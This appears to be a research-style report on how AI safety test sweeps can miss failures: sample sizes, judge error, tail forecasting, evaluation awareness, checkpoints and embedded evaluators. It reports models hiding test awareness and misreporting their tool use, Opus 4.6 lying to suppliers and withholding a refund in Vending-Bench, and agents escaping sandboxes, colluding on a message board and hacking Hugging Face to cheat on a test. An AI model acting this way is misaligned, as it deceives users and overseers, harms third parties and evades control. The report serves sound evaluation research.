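Ordinary benchmarks also contain a lot of overlap. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks. For some widely used ones, including the mathematics test GSM8K and the general knowledge test MMLU, fewer than 20% of the questions were enough to get results close to those of the full set. This suggests that a tester can add hundreds of questions and learn very little. These were tests of general ability, so the finding may not apply to safety prompts. The 20% figure also concerns average scores, and a shortened benchmark could match the average while leaving out the one question that reveals a rare failure.

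### Test prompts are not a sample of real use

Even 100 independent prompts can bound the failure rate only for prompts like those. Testers usually choose difficult or hostile prompts, so the failure rate on a test may be far higher than in ordinary use. It could also be lower than in ordinary use if users find a kind of request that the testers didn't think of, or if the model detects the test and behaves better.

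In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried a more representative method at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated judge then counted the failures. After release, the team ran the same judge on real conversations with the new model to check the predictions.

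When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, predictions from the replayed conversations were right 92% of the time about whether it would become more or less common. Predictions from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. So prompts that are good at provoking failures can be nearly useless for predicting whether users will see more of them.

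The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but the worst was off by a factor of 21. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, but the real figure was 35.2. They attributed most of this error to differences between the test software and the real product rather than changes in what users asked. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also no more accurate than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they did better where rates had changed substantially.

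Outside testers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That loss of accuracy seems acceptable for a method anyone can use, at least for chatbots and for failures that turn up in everyday conversation.

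Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million. By the formula above, the simulation would miss it 90% of the time. A test of 100 prompts is equally likely to miss a failure that occurs 0.1% of the time, because the expected number of failures is 0.1 in both cases.

### Many prompts once, or a few prompts many times?

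AI models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. A tester limited to 100 responses could therefore run 100 prompts once each or ten prompts ten times each.

A tester with time for a hundred tests could run a hundred different prompts once each or ten prompts ten times each. If every prompt has the same 1% chance of failing, both designs miss the problem 37% of the time. If instead 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, a hundred different prompts still miss the problem 37% of the time, but ten prompts miss it 90% of the time (0.99^10), however often the tester repeats them. For any mixture of these cases, spreading the same number of tests over more prompts is at least as likely to reveal a failure, provided that all the prompts come from the same source. Testers running a sweep should therefore normally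 use many different prompts once each.

Repeating a prompt is instead a way to check whether that particular prompt is safe. This matters for misuse because someone who wants harmful help can keep asking. If a prompt works once in 1,000 tries on average, a person who tries it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one response per request. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without trying to get around the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they drew 10,000 random responses to each one, at least one response was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to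 27%. Qwen2.5-7B matched Llama-3.1-8B at 1.6% in the first test, but reached only 64% in the second.

These numbers depend heavily on the judge, which was an AI model. If a judge wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000, its errors are independent, and each prompt gets 10,000 tries, it will flag at least one response to 63% of the prompts whose responses are all safe. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes.

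Testers can also reword a question, which is a middle option between writing a new one and repeating the same one. Angell and colleagues had another AI model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, Phi-4's estimated failure rate was about one in a million, but for one paraphrase of that request it was 19%. A tester who is short of questions will therefore probably learn more from rewording them than from repeating them. A very low failure rate for one exact wording is also weak evidence about the request in general.

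A tester could instead repeat only the prompts whose results are still uncertain. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that this cut the number of responses needed by more than 40% on two tests of AI agents. It helped little on 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, because GPT-4o mini treated nearly all of them alike. Safety sweeps of well-trained models usually have the same problem, because the model refuses nearly every prompt and no prompt obviously needs more testing than the others.

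### When the judge is wrong

So far, the arithmetic has assumed that the judge labels every response correctly. A real judge has a sensitivity, s, and a false-alarm rate, f, just as a mammogram does. The share of all responses that it flags is:

reported rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Take 10,000 responses with a true failure rate of 1%, and a judge that catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe answers:

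- it flags 76 of the 100 unsafe responses
- it flags 198 of the 9,900 safe ones.

That makes 274 flags and a reported rate of 2.7%, nearly three times the true rate. About 72% of the flags are wrong, even though the judge classifies nearly 98% of the responses correctly. The judge also misses 24 unsafe responses, which lowers the reported rate, but the false alarms raise it by more.

If the tester knows s and f, they can solve the equation for p:

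p = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this gives (0.0274 − 0.02) / (0.76 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is the true rate. The formula is called the Rogan-Gladen correction, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for an AI model's failure rate.

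A tester has to estimate both s and f, usually by having people label a sample of responses and comparing their labels with the judge's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how the uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected result. In one of its examples, with a rather inaccurate judge and a practically unlimited number of test responses, getting a 95% confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points took about 200 human labels. An interval of that width may be good enough for comparing two models' exam scores, but it is far too wide to tell a 1% failure rate from a 0.1% one.

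The false-alarm rate is the main difficulty when failures are rare. If the tester in the example believed it was 1% instead of 2%, the corrected failure rate would be 2.3%. If they believed it was 3%, the corrected rate would be negative. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 2% to within half a percentage point would require labeling about 3,000 safe responses by hand, which few testers could do in a week.

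The correction also fails if the judge flags a smaller share of responses than its supposed false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used an AI judge to compare reviews of scientific papers, sets the corrected rate to zero in such cases. That zero means only that flags are no more common than false alarms would be. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations with AI agents that handle transactions, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and no formula could have recovered the failure rate from the judge's flags alone.

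The 76% in the example comes from a real judge, but the 2% is hypothetical. In the Broadwater study, one author labelled 200 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had caught 76% of the failures, and 81% of its flags were correct, which means it had also flagged 17 of the 104 safe responses, or 16%. In the full experiment, it flagged only 0.6% of one model's responses. Putting that figure and these error rates into the formula gives a failure rate of minus 26%, which is impossible. The labelled sample contained a far higher share of flagged responses than the full experiment, so the judge's error rates in the sample probably don't hold for the rest. Broadwater and Broadwater didn't use them for a correction, but a tester short of time might make that mistake.

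Using one set of human labels for several models is risky too. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works on a new set of responses if the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is right or wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this assumption using Youden's J, which equals s − f and runs from 0 for a useless judge to 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when marking Qwen 2.5 but 0.09 when marking Gemma 3. The lower J is, the more the correction magnifies such a mismatch, roughly in proportion to 1/J. In one subject, sharing human labels between models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better.

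Fiedler used exam questions, so the numbers may differ for safety tests. But a developer would naturally want to reuse last year's labels for this year's model, and Fiedler's results are a good reason to check at least some new labels.

When the sample is small, a simpler solution is for a person to read every flagged response. In the example, that means 274 responses out of 10,000, or about three in 100. This removes the false alarms but not the misses, so the tester should also widen the bound for a clean run to about 3/(s × n). With 100 prompts (n) and a sensitivity (s) of 76%, the bound is 3.9% instead of 3%. If the judge catches only a fifth of failures, the bound is about 15%. For a category with 100 responses, it might be best for someone to read them all.

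### Forecasting the worst prompt

Some researchers have tried to get around the rule of three by measuring near misses. A prompt that gets 100 safe responses may still have a small probability of an unsafe one, and testers who can measure that probability can learn something from a run with no failures.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such probabilities to predict the failure rate of the worst prompt in a much larger set. They measured the failure rate of each prompt in a small set, then fitted a curve to the ten highest rates and extended it. The shape of the curve comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

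In a simplified, made-up example, the worst of 100 prompts has a failure rate of 10^−6 (one in a million), and the worst of 1,000 has a rate of 10^−4. The tenfold increase in prompts has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that this pattern continues:

- for 10,000 prompts, the exponent shrinks to about 2.7, so the worst prompt should fail 0.2% of the time
- for 100,000 prompts, it shrinks to about 1.8, so the worst prompt should fail 1.7% of the time.

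A tester who had seen no failures could therefore predict that a large enough group of users would find a prompt that makes the model fail fairly often.

Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They had an AI model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The models tested included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all settings.

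The average forecast error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the prompts instead of just the worst ten, underestimated it 72% of the time. Smaller starting sets gave worse forecasts, as expected when each forecast depends on only ten prompts.

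In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues also took a shortcut by calculating the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions. This takes a single step but ignores every other way to give the same help. In a smaller test closer to real use, they drew at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a keyword. Their forecasts of whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

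The extrapolation was reasonably accurate when the larger set came from the same source as the smaller one and was at most about 1,000 times as big. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users start asking for different things, or when attackers adapt to the model. They think the method could extend to billions of queries, but nobody can easily check a forecast at that scale before release. In a related experiment, their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the error grew as they looked further ahead.

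The method also takes a lot of sampling. A tester who can't see the model's internal probabilities has to estimate them from repeated responses, and sampling each of 1,000 prompts 100 times means collecting 100,000 responses for a single category.

### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate, from fewer responses, how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. Using a technique called importance sampling, they draw responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, in which harmful answers are common, and then correct for how rarely the real model would give those answers.

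To make the unsafe version, they weaken the pattern of internal activity that leads the model to refuse. They can also blend the unsafe version with the original, or let it write only the first few words and have the original finish. This keeps the responses close to what the real model might produce. Each harmful response then counts in proportion to how likely it was under the real model compared with the unsafe one:

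weight = probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version

Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 20% of the time and the real model gives it 0.01% of the time. Each appearance gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. In 500 responses from the unsafe version, the answer appears about 100 times, so the weights add up to about 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, the correct rate. If the tester had drawn 500 responses from the real model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of never seeing the answer.

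On the StrongREJECT requests, Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 responses with results from 10,000 drawn from the real model. The estimates mostly agreed with those results, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses for the same accuracy. It also worked for two other kinds of failure, flattery and made-up facts, and its advantage was largest when failures were rarest.

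The comparison left out prompts for which 10,000 ordinary responses contained no harmful answer, because there was nothing to compare the estimates with. It therefore supports the method only for failure rates down to about one in 10,000. Some of the method's estimates were far lower, including one of five in a trillion, and no one has checked those.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst failure rate among "unseen" prompts, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the 7,725 paraphrases of the 309 requests at random, so the unseen prompts were mostly new wordings of requests already used to fit the method. The result shows that the method can predict how a model handles new wordings, but it is much weaker evidence about new subjects, which are the bigger worry in a sweep.

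Importance sampling also requires access to the model's internal workings, which developers have but outside testers usually don't. The experiments used fairly small models that answered a single message without reasoning first, so the method might be harder to apply to today's AI agents.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes an alternative that needs only prompts and responses. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long response, one in ten of those produces a very long one, and one in ten of those produces an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long response is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. At each step, the method searches near the worst prompts found so far. It needed as few as 200 responses and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

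However, Eshra and colleagues looked for runaway and repetitive responses, whose severity a computer can measure on a continuous scale. Harmful help may be harder to measure this way, because a refusal often doesn't show how close the model came to answering. The researchers also generated their prompts from an artificial mathematical distribution, and they warn that their results don't estimate how often users would see the problem.

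## What can a sweep miss however many prompts it runs?

Running more prompts reduces the uncertainty that comes from a small sample, but not an error that affects every prompt in the same way. If the tester's method hides an ability, a sweep of 10,000 prompts will miss it just as a sweep of 100 did, and the larger sample will make the wrong result look more trustworthy.

A sweep of any size can miss a harm for several reasons. The tester may not bring out the model's full ability, or the model may refuse to show it. The model may recognise the test and behave better than usual. The tester may have a different checkpoint from the one the company releases. Nobody may have thought to list the harm, or it may appear only during long tasks.

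A deep test would correct some of these errors and repeat others. UK AISI tests in tiers, starting with quick automated tests and moving to more intensive ones if the results are concerning or surprising. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how far a lower tier can stand in for a higher one as an open scientific question, and mentions false negatives as one way the substitution could fail.

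### Weak elicitation

A sweep usually gives every model the same prompts and tools, because nobody has time to adapt them to each new model. The score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, which could be slightly or much higher.

A model's test results can depend heavily on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work. In one of Anthropic's tests in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of low-level code run faster. It achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold, more than double its result with the standard one. Anthropic treats a 300-fold speedup as equal to about 40 hours of expert work, so a tester who used only the standard scaffold would have put the model below that mark.

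On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, using a team of agents instead of one raised the same model's score only from 83.7% to 86.6%. Part of the contrast arises because a percentage score can't go above 100, while a speedup has no fixed limit. But a tester can't know in advance whether better tools would add three points or double the result, so no formula can correct for poor elicitation the way the Rogan-Gladen formula corrects for a poor judge.

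OpenAI found something similar with GPT-5.5, whose measured performance on simulated networks changed materially with the choice of scaffold. It concludes that claims about ability are "only as strong as the elicitation behind them", but adds that a standard scaffold may be the right choice for comparing systems under identical conditions. The designer of a sweep may therefore have to choose between the set-up that gives the fairest comparison with last year's model and the one most likely to reveal a dangerous ability.

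A deep test would help here. UK AISI's middle tier takes one to two weeks and includes elicitation by hand for the particular model, but UK AISI says it is still far from being able to claim that it gets close to what a well-motivated attacker might achieve. Testers can also overestimate a model's abilities if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score, so UK AISI keeps the two sets separate.

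A model could also underperform on purpose, in which case better tools might not reveal what it can do.

### Refusals that hide an ability

SecureBio's zero scores for the safeguarded GPT-5 were an extreme case of refusals hiding a model's ability. More often, the model refuses some requests and answers others, and the result looks like an ordinary low score.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, measured what four models knew separately from how often they refused. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so to test knowledge they used chemistry questions that are relevant to weapons but harmless enough not to be refused. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

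| Model | Correct answers to the knowledge questions | Compliance with the dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

A sweep that used only the dangerous requests would have flagged GPT-4o and grouped the other three models together. But o1 scored as high as GPT-4o on the knowledge questions and far higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it would be the most worrying of those three if someone stole it or bypassed its refusals. A sweep that used only the knowledge questions would have rated o1 and GPT-4o alike, although GPT-4o complied with the dangerous requests at least three times as often.

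The models are old now, and Bowen and colleagues present the exercise as a proof of concept, not a safety evaluation. Answering chemistry exam questions is also very different from making a weapon. But their workaround is useful to outside testers, who often can't get a version of a model without safeguards.

A deep test fixes this problem only if the testers have a helpful-only version or can break the safeguards. Twenty experts with the ordinary product might get the same refusals as the sweep. Of the five errors, this is probably the easiest for a developer to avoid, since it can run the sweep on a helpful-only version, as OpenAI's framework in effect requires, and test the refusals separately.

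The settings that bring out the most ability may differ from those that bring out the most compliance with harmful requests. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was more likely to go along with such requests when extended thinking was off or effort was set to "low". A tester who ran everything at maximum effort would measure ability well but might overestimate how reliably the model refuses.

### Models that recognise a test

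A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better during the test. This can happen without a hidden plan, because the model may have learned what examiners tend to reward.

Developers and testers have seen more evaluation awareness since early 2025. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports rates of 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. These are different models from different developers, so the two figures don't show a steady trend. More importantly, covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers reduced the awareness and rarer when they increased it, which makes it hard to dismiss awareness as a harmless remark in the model's reasoning. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Apollo tested Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026 and found the highest rate it had yet observed.

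A made-up example shows why extra prompts don't help. Suppose that a model does something harmful in 2% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 80% of the test prompts. The rate the tester measures is:

0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.4%

However many prompts the tester runs, the measured rate will settle at 0.4%, a fifth of the true rate of 2%. A sweep of 100 prompts would find no failures 67% of the time, compared with 13% if the model couldn't recognise tests.

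In practice the tester doesn't know the 80%, and UK AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 suggest that counting how often a model mentions being tested can give a misleading estimate of it. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when shown two conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for guessing. When shown test conversations one at a time, it recognised 45.5% as tests, up from 12.5%. So the newer model was better at spotting tests but mentioned them less often. Anthropic reached much the same conclusion from its own work, writing that the model "is not consistently forthright about this awareness".

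### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo's work on the same model is a rare published case of a tester deciding that its results were meaningless. Apollo received early checkpoints on January 24 and 26, 2026. Anthropic had published the system card by February 6, so Apollo had less than two weeks.

Apollo found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model often said it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It therefore declined to give a formal assessment. In their joint summary, Apollo and Anthropic advise against counting the tests as evidence either way about whether the model is aligned.

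Evaluation awareness and the shortage of time therefore both contributed to the decision. Apollo said it couldn't solve the problem before the release, not that the problem was unsolvable. It had seen nothing egregious, so the decision wasn't a warning about the model.

UK AISI faced the same difficulty but reported that it had found no sabotage, adding that evaluation awareness complicated the validity of this result. Both approaches are defensible, but Apollo's "no assessment" is harder to misread. Someone compiling a table of results could easily copy UK AISI's "no instances found" without the caveat, making it look like a pass. Apollo also saw high levels of the model mentioning being tested, while UK AISI saw 2.3%. They used different scenarios and perhaps different checkpoints, which may fully explain the difference.

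A deep test would not have done better if it consisted of more conversations of the same sort. A longer test gives experts time to build more realistic situations, but it also gives the model more chances to notice something artificial. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need white-box access, meaning the ability to examine a model's internal workings. Anthropic used such access on Opus 4.6 to suppress the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness, then repeated some of its tests. Outsiders who can only send prompts can't do this, so they depend heavily on reading the model's written reasoning. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that competition may push developers towards designs that no longer produce reasoning people can read.

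### The wrong checkpoint

Outside testers often start before the model is finished, because otherwise they would have no time to test it. Apollo got two checkpoints of Opus 4.6 in three days. In April 2026, it tested a version of GPT-5.5 that it described as a "representative final checkpoint", but that description doesn't establish how closely the checkpoint matched the finished model.

Models change between checkpoints. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 and found that some did better in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while others did better in cybersecurity or autonomous work, so it took the highest score that any version achieved in each area. A tester with only one version can't do that, and may have the one that is weakest in the category that matters.

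A model's tendencies can also change. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face breach, it found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common as training went on. A tester who checked an early version from that run would have seen less of it.

A deep test repeats the error if it uses the same early checkpoint as the sweep, which is common because slow tests have to start first. Testers can repeat the sweep's automated tests on the final version with little effort and look for changes. UK AISI did something similar with Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model. Matching automated scores are only indirect evidence that a deep test would give the same result, but checking them is better than assuming it would.

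The same checkpoint can behave differently in different software. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the computers around it during a hacking test. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A rate measured in one set-up may therefore be a very poor estimate of the rate in the other, either too high or too low.

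### Harms that nobody listed

A sweep tests only for the harm categories on its list, in the settings its designers chose. It gives no result for a harm outside that coverage, however many prompts it runs, and the lack of a result can look like a clean result.

Sometimes a test finds such a harm by accident. In early 2026, the testing company Andon Labs ran Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench 2, which measures how much money a model can make by running a simulated vending machine business for a year. Opus 4.6 got the best score so far, but it also tried to fix prices with its competitors, lied to suppliers, and promised a customer a $3.50 refund, then reasoned that it could skip the payment. The model's instructions were to do what it takes to maximise profits, so this may not predict its behaviour elsewhere. But if asked "Would you lie to a customer about a refund?", the model would almost certainly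 have said no. The dishonesty appeared only after many steps, when the model had a balance to protect and a reason to save money.

A sweep can also miss a known harm that appears mainly in a setting it doesn't test. Anthropic ran a small set of trials in which the model could use a computer with office programs. It found misuse that was absent or much rarer in text conversations, including a spreadsheet with detailed instructions for making mustard gas. Chemical weapons are on every developer's list of harms, but a sweep made up of chat prompts would not have found this misuse. Opus 4.5 gave similar results in the same trials, which suggests that Anthropic had released it with the same weakness.

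Whether a deep test would help depends on why the sweep missed the harm. A deep test is the right tool for a harm that takes long work to uncover, provided that someone refers its category for deep testing. If nobody has thought of the harm, there is no category to refer. Expert red teaming can explore somewhat beyond the listed categories, although UK AISI notes that it usually covers fewer areas than automated tests and tries each scenario only once.

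Anthropic has tried to automate open-ended exploration. It started twenty AI auditors at once, pooled their results, had a model suggest twenty new directions, and repeated this about fifty times. The search clarified several ways Opus 4.6 could fail but turned up nothing that contradicted the main findings. This is only partly reassuring, because the auditors are themselves AI models and may overlook the same things as the people who designed the sweep.

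### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious known harm of this kind happened during testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to an internal research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never intended to release.

The trouble began in training, two months earlier. OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, but let them install software through a shared internal service. The agents turned this service into a message board and a route to the internet. The main events were:

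- May 12: an agent left a note on the service asking other agents for a missing file.
- May 26: an agent used the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who later dealt with the problem didn't learn how significant it was.
- July 4: the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations.
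- July 8: agents rebuilt the message board and regained access to the internet.
- July 10 to 13: agents found exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws, broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.
- July 19: a security alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test. ExploitGym contains 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents soon had the right answers but kept attacking other systems to make those answers look legitimate, because they had read that the test also checked how the answers were found. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the effort gained them nothing.

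METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour independently. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13 and that 700 joined the attack. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI. Their agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, so they didn't judge whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were adequate.

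Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. This is clearly right for the main model. It was not released, so no outside tester would have received it, and the harm had already happened by the time a release test would normally take place.

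The argument is a little weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, because OpenAI did release it and testers had access to it. In its assessment, Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. The breach doesn't contradict that finding, because cheating on a test isn't the same as scheming, and a comparison with other models doesn't show that any of them is safe. Still, an ordinary test would probably not have revealed the behaviour, which required a task with no legitimate solution, an unusually large reasoning budget, and hundreds of agents that could leave messages for each other.

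The behavior would have been even harder to detect in the usual product software. If a model attacked its surroundings in 10% of runs in the research set-up, and the rate were a hundred times lower in the product software, or 0.1%, a tester who made 100 runs there would see no attacks about 90% of the time.

In a sense, a deep test did find the problem, because ExploitGym, a long and difficult evaluation, brought the behaviour out. But OpenAI didn't run its system for monitoring models' reasoning during these evaluations, so nobody was watching. It now estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

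### What a deep test would catch

The table applies only if someone runs a deep test even though the sweep raised no concern. If both stages share a blind spot, a deep test that also finds nothing adds little evidence of safety.

| Error | Would a deep test catch it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Often, but it may still fall short of a determined attacker | Better tools, and more time with the model |
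| Refusals that hide an ability | Only with a helpful-only version or broken safeguards | Running the sweep on a helpful-only version |
| Evaluation awareness | Often not, if it relies on more staged situations | Access to the model's internals, and evidence from real use |
| Wrong checkpoint | No, if it uses the same checkpoint | Repeating the sweep on the final version |
| Harm that needs long work | Usually, if the tasks are long and realistic enough | Monitoring during training and internal use |
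| Harm on nobody's list | Only by luck or open-ended exploration | Reports of incidents, and testers with different backgrounds |

### Should testing move inside the companies?

Some testers have argued for a different kind of access because deep tests share errors with the sweep. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compared release tests to crash tests for cars, which make sense when the main danger is to the customer. Since theft and internal use can do harm before release, METR wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

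Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) also argues that a model secretly pursuing its own aims can escape detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and nobody can follow its reasoning. Apollo suspects that both may be true of a finished model but not of every earlier checkpoint, because the tendency might appear openly for a while before training hides it. If so, testing only the final version means testing when the tendency is hardest to detect.

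Apollo says it is very uncertain about this. It also says that nobody has yet seen such a model emerge in practice, so nobody knows how to test for one, even with perfect access. It proposes testing intermediate checkpoints first, then inspecting the training data and reviewing how the developer responded to warning signs. A developer that sees troubling reasoning and trains on better examples may have solved the problem or only hidden it, and only someone who knows about the change can ask which happened.

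By September, leaders of several AI companies had committed to putting these ideas into practice by hosting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear rules for escalating concerns. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, added that evaluators should have full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on what they find.

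The first agreements, which OpenAI signed with four assessors on November 16, are more modest. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, examining whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the company's control over them. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Apollo had itself warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access, resources or influence over decisions.

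Developers also have good reasons to keep testing before release. METR criticizes release tests but says they are probably necessary, because they can prevent harm by customers, such as cybercrime or the spread of knowledge about weapons. OpenAI says outside testing has influenced its deployment decisions. Testing earlier also makes the checkpoint problem worse. The refusals, filters and monitors that protect the public may not be final until shortly before release, so nobody can test them properly mid-training.

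The Hugging Face case supports embedded evaluators less than it first appears to. OpenAI's own staff, who had as much access as any outsider could hope for, saw warning signs in late May, and the breach still happened six weeks later. Embedded evaluators might have understood the signs better, or their memo might have reached the wrong people, so GovAI's rules for escalation seem at least as important as access. Chan told Axios that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but that none solves the underlying difficulty of containing something "much smarter than you".

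Moving some of the work earlier could still make the last few days before a release more useful. Apollo points out that release tests delay a launch, while an assessment of training can run alongside the training itself. If embedded evaluators did the slow search for deception and sabotage, testers with a week before launch could focus on misuse and safeguards, where a sweep of the final product is more likely to find something.

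## What result should trigger deeper testing?

A sweep gives each harm category a score, and the tester has to decide how high a score justifies a deep test. Lowering that threshold catches more of the dangerous categories but also uses more expert time on harmless ones. The right threshold depends largely on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous category than to run an unnecessary deep test.

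### Misses against false alarms

In the earlier worked example, the sweep had a sensitivity of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Both numbers change when the tester moves the trigger.

Suppose harmless categories score 30 out of 100 on average and dangerous ones score 50. In each group the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds lie within 10 points of the average. The groups overlap, so no trigger score separates them reliably. The table again assumes 12 categories, three of them dangerous.

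| Trigger | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Categories referred, on average | Dangerous categories missed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 2% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 43 | 76% | 10% | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 84% | 16% | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 35 | 93% | 31% | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 98% | 50% | 7.4 | 0.07 |

A trigger of 43 gives almost exactly the sweep from the worked example. Lowering it to 35 catches another half a dangerous category on average but requires about 2.4 more deep tests. Lowering it again to 30 requires nearly two more deep tests and catches only another 0.13 of a category.

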